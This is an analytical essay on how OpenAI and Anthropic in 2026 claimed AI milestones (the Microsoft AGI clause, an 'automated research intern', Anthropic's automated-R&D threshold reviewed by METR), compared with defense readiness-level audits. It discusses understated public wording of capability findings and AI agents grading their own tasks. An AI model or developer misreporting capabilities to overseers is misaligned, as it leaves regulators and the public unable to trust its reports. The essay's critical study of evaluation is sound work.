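Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on the scale. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but none of the scale's five levels uses that test.

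### AGI in a contract

OpenAI once had a strong financial reason to settle what AGI meant. For years its agreement with Microsoft, a major shareholder, provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the test changed:

| Source of the terms | How anyone would know that AGI had arrived |
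|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Systems outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| A 2023 agreement, which The Information described in December 2024 | OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| The October 2025 agreement | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
| The April 2026 amendment | OpenAI's announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel |

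The profit test replaced a vague phrase with a number, but profit has little to do with generality. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that does one job well. The test also depended on whether the systems *could* generate the profits, so the two companies might still have argued about a forecast.

The October 2025 terms were much closer to an independent assessment. OpenAI would declare AGI, but a panel would have to confirm it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed the declaration or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 either way, so the companies had reduced how much depended on the panel's decision.

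In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a license through 2032, though it would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applies.

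They are probably right, although OpenAI published only a summary of the new terms and didn't say that it had abolished the panel. The full contract could still define AGI, but if neither the payments nor the license depends on AGI, the panel has little left to decide. The requirement for outside verification seems to have lasted about six months without anyone using it.

### OpenAI's research intern

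Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had met the first goal. That goal is a company milestone rather than a level on OpenAI's five-step scale.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten might qualify, as would one that finished nine.

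Much of the evidence in September was about how heavily OpenAI's staff used the agents. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) describes this evidence as mostly about spending. Another figure put the agents' work at 3.1 workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Heavy use is some evidence of ability, since researchers presumably wouldn't keep paying for agents that never helped, but it can't show how often the agents succeed.

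Even a success rate would depend heavily on which tasks the staff handed over. Suppose agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from half to three-quarters, the overall rate rises from 50 to 65 percent, even though the agents are no better.

Gear Live notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That makes the claim a self-assessment.

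The definition doesn't commit OpenAI to do anything once it has an intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the wider trend the same weekend with an essay calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's claim concerns how fast its AI is improving, and it comes with a more precise definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds covers AI that automates research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways:

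- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.
- The company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a company would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. The rate being doubled has to be the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

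In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its statements about the threshold changed within about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the documents:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original securities filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward |
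| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Safety document for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one covers a single model and the other covers the company's research as a whole. Anthropic wrote that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

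It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores could miss the time when precautions would help most. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. This forecast made the company look more dangerous, so it's harder to dismiss as advertising than OpenAI's claim, although investors might welcome faster progress.

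### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research several times in 2026. In its first review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and how little its questions could distinguish.

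Anthropic's next risk report came in August, in a public version and a longer private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

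METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It considered the public wording an understatement and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader who saw only that statement could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3, much further from the company's threshold.

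In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they hadn't.

METR published that review on November 5 with a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators had worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The evaluators didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

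Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
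| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty produce the wider range in the third row, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

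A more serious problem is that Anthropic may have gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. If the real early rate was 20 percent higher than the measured one, the speed-up factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. This matters for the threshold because the policy compares the new rate with the company's fastest sustained rate. The lower estimate for all developers could be a sign of this problem, but METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

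METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that other causes had mattered in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would still fit the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly be a substantial cause.

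### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling each researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, it requires an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this calculation. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in METR's study. Cotra assumes that researchers' time and computing power for experiments matter about equally to progress. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that they would have to work roughly 10 times as fast, and interprets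 METR's study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff gave a similar number, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The similarity is weak support for either number, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions.

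The amount of code supports the same conclusion but doesn't narrow the range much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied each researcher was more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

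### What the public can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The material the evaluators couldn't share included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November 10 decision partly on what it expected from those models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence.

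Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a description of how to do AI research faster would be useful to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As a result, the public has to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

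Public data alone would have given a weaker result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump and then continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz praises the company for allowing the study and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

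### What followed from meeting the threshold

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behavior. It also plans to publish risk reports and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them. The policy sets out stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models against theft by well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic doesn't commit to adopting those on its own. In the November 10 filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

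On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He presented this as a small first step toward a speed limit, not as something the threshold required.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called Amodei's offer badly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considered Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

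## Which of these failures should be expected in AGI level claims?

AGI level claims will probably hide uneven abilities and rest on flexible definitions. OpenAI's research intern already shows signs of both. It's less clear that financial incentives will raise ratings or that safety obligations will lower them, since the claims of 2026 include examples both ways.

The table turns five failures from the defense and space audits into predictions that could prove false.

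| Prediction | What would count against it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| One level hides a system's weakest abilities | Results are similar across the abilities the level covers | Held for the research intern |
| A developer narrows a definition until its claim holds | The developer publishes a test beforehand and keeps to it | Some support |
| A developer claims an achievement on results it only expects | The developer relies on results it already has | Little support |
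| Claims that bring money run high, and claims that trigger duties run low or go unmade | Developers pass up a profitable claim or volunteer a costly one | Mixed |
| Outside reviewers with full access give a different rating | They mostly agree with the developer | Not fully tested, but METR's partial access led to a similar estimate |

These predictions are inferences from the audits, but two published works support parts of the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that companies have an interest in how people define AGI. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) combines TRLs with two other scales to rate how ready an AI project is. Both works appeared before OpenAI and Anthropic made their claims, so neither tests the predictions against those claims.

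The predictions came after the claims, so a match between them is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. There are also only two big claims to check.

### What a single level leaves out

The Space Development Agency's rating for a whole satellite did not show that the flight software had started at TRL 4. An AGI level covers many more abilities than a satellite has parts, so it can leave out more weaknesses of this kind.

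*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, describes a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" treats every system as either narrow or general. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead grades generality in several steps, which would separate a system that has mastered six kinds of work from one that has mastered 60. But a reader still couldn't tell from the grade which kinds of work the system does badly.

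*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. It sorts abilities into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and tests each family with several sets of tasks:

- A system's score in a family is its lowest result on any set of tasks in that family.
- The system reaches a level only if its score in every family passes that level's threshold.

This is close to GAO's rule that a group of technologies takes the level of its least mature member. It prevents a strong ability from hiding a weak one. But a system with hundreds of test results will nearly always have at least one bad result, so the rule could leave a very useful system at the lowest level.

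Vasquez and colleagues also use a minimum rule, and they rate each project at the breadth its developers claim. A translation system tested only on legal contracts might get a high level for translating contracts and a much lower one for translating in general. The idea of rating by breadth comes from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who found in their work for the European Commission that only narrow AI applications had reached high readiness.

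### The research intern, task by task

OpenAI's September milestone is a single pass-or-fail claim that its agents can do an intern's research tasks under human direction. In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by length of task:

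| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If the pass mark were 50 percent, the agents would pass on the average of these two results (52 percent) but fail on the lower one.

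*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* summarizes Udinmwen (2026) as finding that agents failed 75 percent of the coding tasks, but they may have finished some of those after a person stepped in. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows that kind of help, and the agents often need it. In the six months before its September post, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

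The longest tasks in EconoTimes' figures take eight hours, but the definition includes tasks of a few days. In October the success rate fell by about a quarter, from 46 to 35 percent, when task length doubled. As a rough extrapolation, if the rate kept falling by a quarter with each doubling, agents would complete about 27 percent of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours and 20 percent of those that take 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days. The same calculation for March gives only about 4 percent for tasks of 16 to 32 hours.

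On these numbers OpenAI's claim is probably true as worded. A system that finishes a fifth of such tasks alone, and presumably more with help, "can" carry them out. OpenAI's staff also seem to value the agents highly:

- Noam Brown, a senior researcher, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*.
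- In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the answer.

But someone who heard only that OpenAI had built an "intern" couldn't have guessed that its success rate was three times higher for one kind of task than for another.

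Whether the weak results matter depends on what an intern has to do. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but few people expect an intern to plan a laboratory's research. Whether an intern must be able to write code for running models is more debatable, since some researchers need it and others don't. The Navy faced a similar question when it decided which of the Columbia submarine's technologies were critical. OpenAI's definition doesn't list the tasks an intern must be able to do, so a critic can't show that OpenAI left one out.

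OpenAI published the low figure itself two months after announcing the milestone, which is more than the Space Development Agency did with its flight software. But at least in the September version, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the agents being tested failed more often on the excluded tasks than on the others, the published success rates were too high.

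Outside tests are much more favorable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of publicly available models, the best of which complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At OpenAI, agents were succeeding about half the time on tasks of only two to four hours, so the task lengths differ by a factor of roughly ten.

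Much of the gap may exist because METR and OpenAI measured different things. METR's figure is for tasks with checkable answers, while OpenAI's researchers gave agents whatever work they needed done and sometimes stepped in when an agent might have succeeded alone. Some of the models also differed. Still, the comparison resembles the step from simulated conditions at TRL 6 to real ones at TRL 7.

### Did the definition get narrower?

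OpenAI's description of its planned AI research intern changed during 2026. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the company planned "an autonomous AI research intern" that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. By September, OpenAI described the intern as a system that worked "under human direction".

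This looks like the Space Development Agency's decision to replace a large final demonstration with a series of smaller ones, but the evidence for narrowing is weaker than it seems. The words "by itself" may be Heaven's own explanation. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing the intern as a system "that you can delegate tasks to", which suggests that a person was always meant to give the directions. Pachocki also mentioned tasks that would take a person a few days, so OpenAI didn't shorten the tasks.

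Aguilera Briones suggests distinguishing a reasonable revision from a moved goalpost by asking who changed the definition, how they did it, and what public reason they gave. OpenAI does badly on the last question because its September post doesn't mention the earlier wording. It also never set a required success rate in advance, so it had none to lower.

For AGI itself, a company may not need to change a definition at all, because it can choose a convenient one. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

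| What the definition measures | Did the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale such as "Levels of AGI" | No |
| Match with a full profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Speed at learning unfamiliar tasks | No |
| Ability to replace human workers | Not enough evidence |

The claim satisfied only the definition that lets the claimant pick the tasks. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and newer systems might do better, so the exact answers matter less than how much they vary.

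Publishing thresholds beforehand would make narrowing easier to spot. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets such thresholds for its proposed AGI levels. At one of the lower levels, an agent has to use at least three tools and succeed at least 60 percent of the time when conditions change slightly. A company could still choose easy tasks, but others could tell if it accepted a lower success rate.

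### Credit for future results

The Space Development Agency expected its Tranche 1 satellites to reach TRL 9 after a demonstration that hadn't happened. Anthropic's November claim that it had met its threshold for automated research also relied partly on what it expected from later models.

The two cases are less alike than they sound because TRL 9 is a claim of success, which expected results can't support. Anthropic's threshold is a warning, which has to be based on expected results because it would be useless after the event.

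The prediction therefore makes sense only for claims of achievement, and OpenAI's milestone claim counts against it because OpenAI measured agents its researchers were already using. OpenAI rightly presented its more ambitious automated researcher, which it hasn't built, as a goal for March 2028. One claim is too few to reject the prediction, though, and the evidence against it would be stronger if OpenAI's published success rates covered tasks lasting several days.

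### Money and duties

A contractor can lose work by admitting to a low TRL, and an AI developer has a similar reason to rate its own system generously when a claim could attract customers or investors. OpenAI's marketing piece *The work now within reach*, which describes what businesses can do with more capable models, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday from the company's research post. This shows a motive to exaggerate but doesn't show that OpenAI did.

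OpenAI also apparently never declared AGI while its agreement with Microsoft still gave it a reason to, though this could have been its most valuable claim. The need to convince an expert panel may have discouraged a premature claim, or OpenAI may have thought its systems weren't good enough.

Companies can be expected to rate themselves too low on claims that trigger duties. Anthropic's August report fits this prediction, because METR considered the report's public wording an understatement. But three months later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, which doesn't fit.

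OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6 Astra model doesn't fit either. On August 7 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. It restricted the model to more secure research environments without waiting for a final answer. Over the next week, the computing power that the affected research used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent.

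The restriction affected OpenAI less than that figure suggests, because researchers appear to have moved much of the computing power to other models. The increase on those models offset about 85 percent of the drop, and OpenAI's percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A threshold that required a company to stop all its frontier research would test the company's honesty much more severely.

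Aguilera Briones points out that one company can benefit from both kinds of claim by telling investors that AGI is close and regulators that it is far away. Comparing what a company tells each audience in the same month would be a fairly good test of this. The prediction that companies withhold some claims that would hurt them is harder to check, because a withheld claim leaves no public record.

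### Would outsiders give a different rating?

The Army lowered some of its contractors' ratings after checking them. METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest equivalent in AI, and METR's estimate of the speed-up was close to Anthropic's private estimate. This isn't a complete test of the prediction, since METR didn't try the unreleased models.

Reviewers will probably disagree more about AGI levels than about a speed-up factor, because the levels leave more to interpretation. Even TRLs leave room for error after five decades of definitions and examples. Vasquez and colleagues describe an AI assistant that other researchers had trained to estimate TRLs. It matched the experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. That compares a machine with people, so it's only a loose guide to how often two people would agree.

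Outsiders won't always give the lower rating. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. The testers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. In its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that Astra matched and then surpassed people on this measure. The plot of the comparison covers only the levels that Astra completed, but the result was still better than the testers had predicted.

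*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic problem with self-assessment. It proves, under its own formal definition of AGI, that no AI agent can contain a procedure that always correctly decides whether an agent is AGI. It also proves that no outside program can do this for every possible agent. Evaluators can still test one system on a fixed set of tasks and report the margin of error.

### Where the comparison breaks down

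Several researchers doubt that TRLs suit AI at all, and Vasquez and colleagues cite a growing literature on the problem. Engineers designed TRLs for hardware and software that behave predictably, whereas an AI system depends on its data, can give different answers to the same question, and may get worse when conditions change. In one of the cited studies, defense experts told Browne and colleagues that TRLs were ineffective for AI. The team's own scale adds factors such as governance and data, and a commercial system at TRL 9 can score as low as 1 on it.

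Other researchers would keep TRLs but add to them. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Feather, Costello and colleagues, 2022) adds a second scale for trust because the abilities of autonomous systems develop so quickly. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) also proposes rating whether a system's users know its limits, though it acknowledges that such ratings can be subjective.

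These are good reasons not to rate an AI system by TRL alone. They weaken the predictions above less, because those predictions are about how people rate their own work. A company can choose a flattering definition whether its product is a satellite or a chatbot. Four other differences matter more.

**Outsiders can easily test public AI models.** Nobody outside the Space Development Agency could test its satellites in orbit. But thousands of people can try a public AI model the day it is released, so an exaggerated claim about it may not last long. Such testing offers less protection against exaggeration in the biggest claims of 2026, which were about how well AI worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

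**AI improves within months.** METR estimates that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a company exaggerates that length by a factor of four, its claim could come true in about seven months. GAO's satellite audit ran from October 2023 to January 2026, long enough for more than seven doublings at that pace. A premature claim can still do harm if a hospital cuts its staff in January because of an ability that models don't gain until August. Fast progress can also make an honest rating too low within weeks.

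**AGI has no fixed product or place of use.** Engineers must test a technology in its operational environment before it can reach TRL 7, but a system that can do most intellectual work has no single environment. Outsiders therefore couldn't check a claim of "Level 3 AGI" as they would check a TRL. Developers can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. OpenAI's research intern, for example, has a workplace and a rough job description, so outsiders could in principle check it much as they would a TRL.

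When a weapon program overrates its technology, the mistake eventually shows up as delays and extra costs. A company that declares AGI too early doesn't have to deliver anything by a particular date, so no overrun exposes the false claim. This makes exaggeration safer for AI developers than for contractors. Companies that set a target date for AGI are a partial exception, but a company under pressure to meet its date can change its definition of AGI, whereas a satellite builder can't redefine a launch.

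### Why the audits give no error rate

The audits can't establish how often defense and space programs overrate their technology, a rate that could serve as a starting estimate for AI companies. Auditors don't choose programs at random, and Congress often chooses for them. A Senate committee's report called for the audit of the missile-warning satellites, and a House committee's report called for the one on the Columbia submarine. Both programs were very expensive and important.

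This kind of selection can distort the result. If 20 of 200 programs overrate their technology, the true rate is 10 percent. But if auditors examine the ten programs that worry Congress most and find that six did, the rate in their reports is 60 percent.

GAO found that 18 of 40 middle-tier programs started with immature technology. That 45 percent counts programs that went ahead early, whether or not their ratings were accurate, so it isn't an error rate for the ratings. A program office that accurately reports TRL 4 and starts anyway may be taking a foolish risk, but it hasn't exaggerated the technology's readiness.

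The Army's check of M-SHORAD Increment 3 came closer to measuring false ratings, but GAO gives no figures for it. Even an exact figure might not apply to AI, because the Army's contractors had to use the government's definitions, while AI developers mostly write their own.
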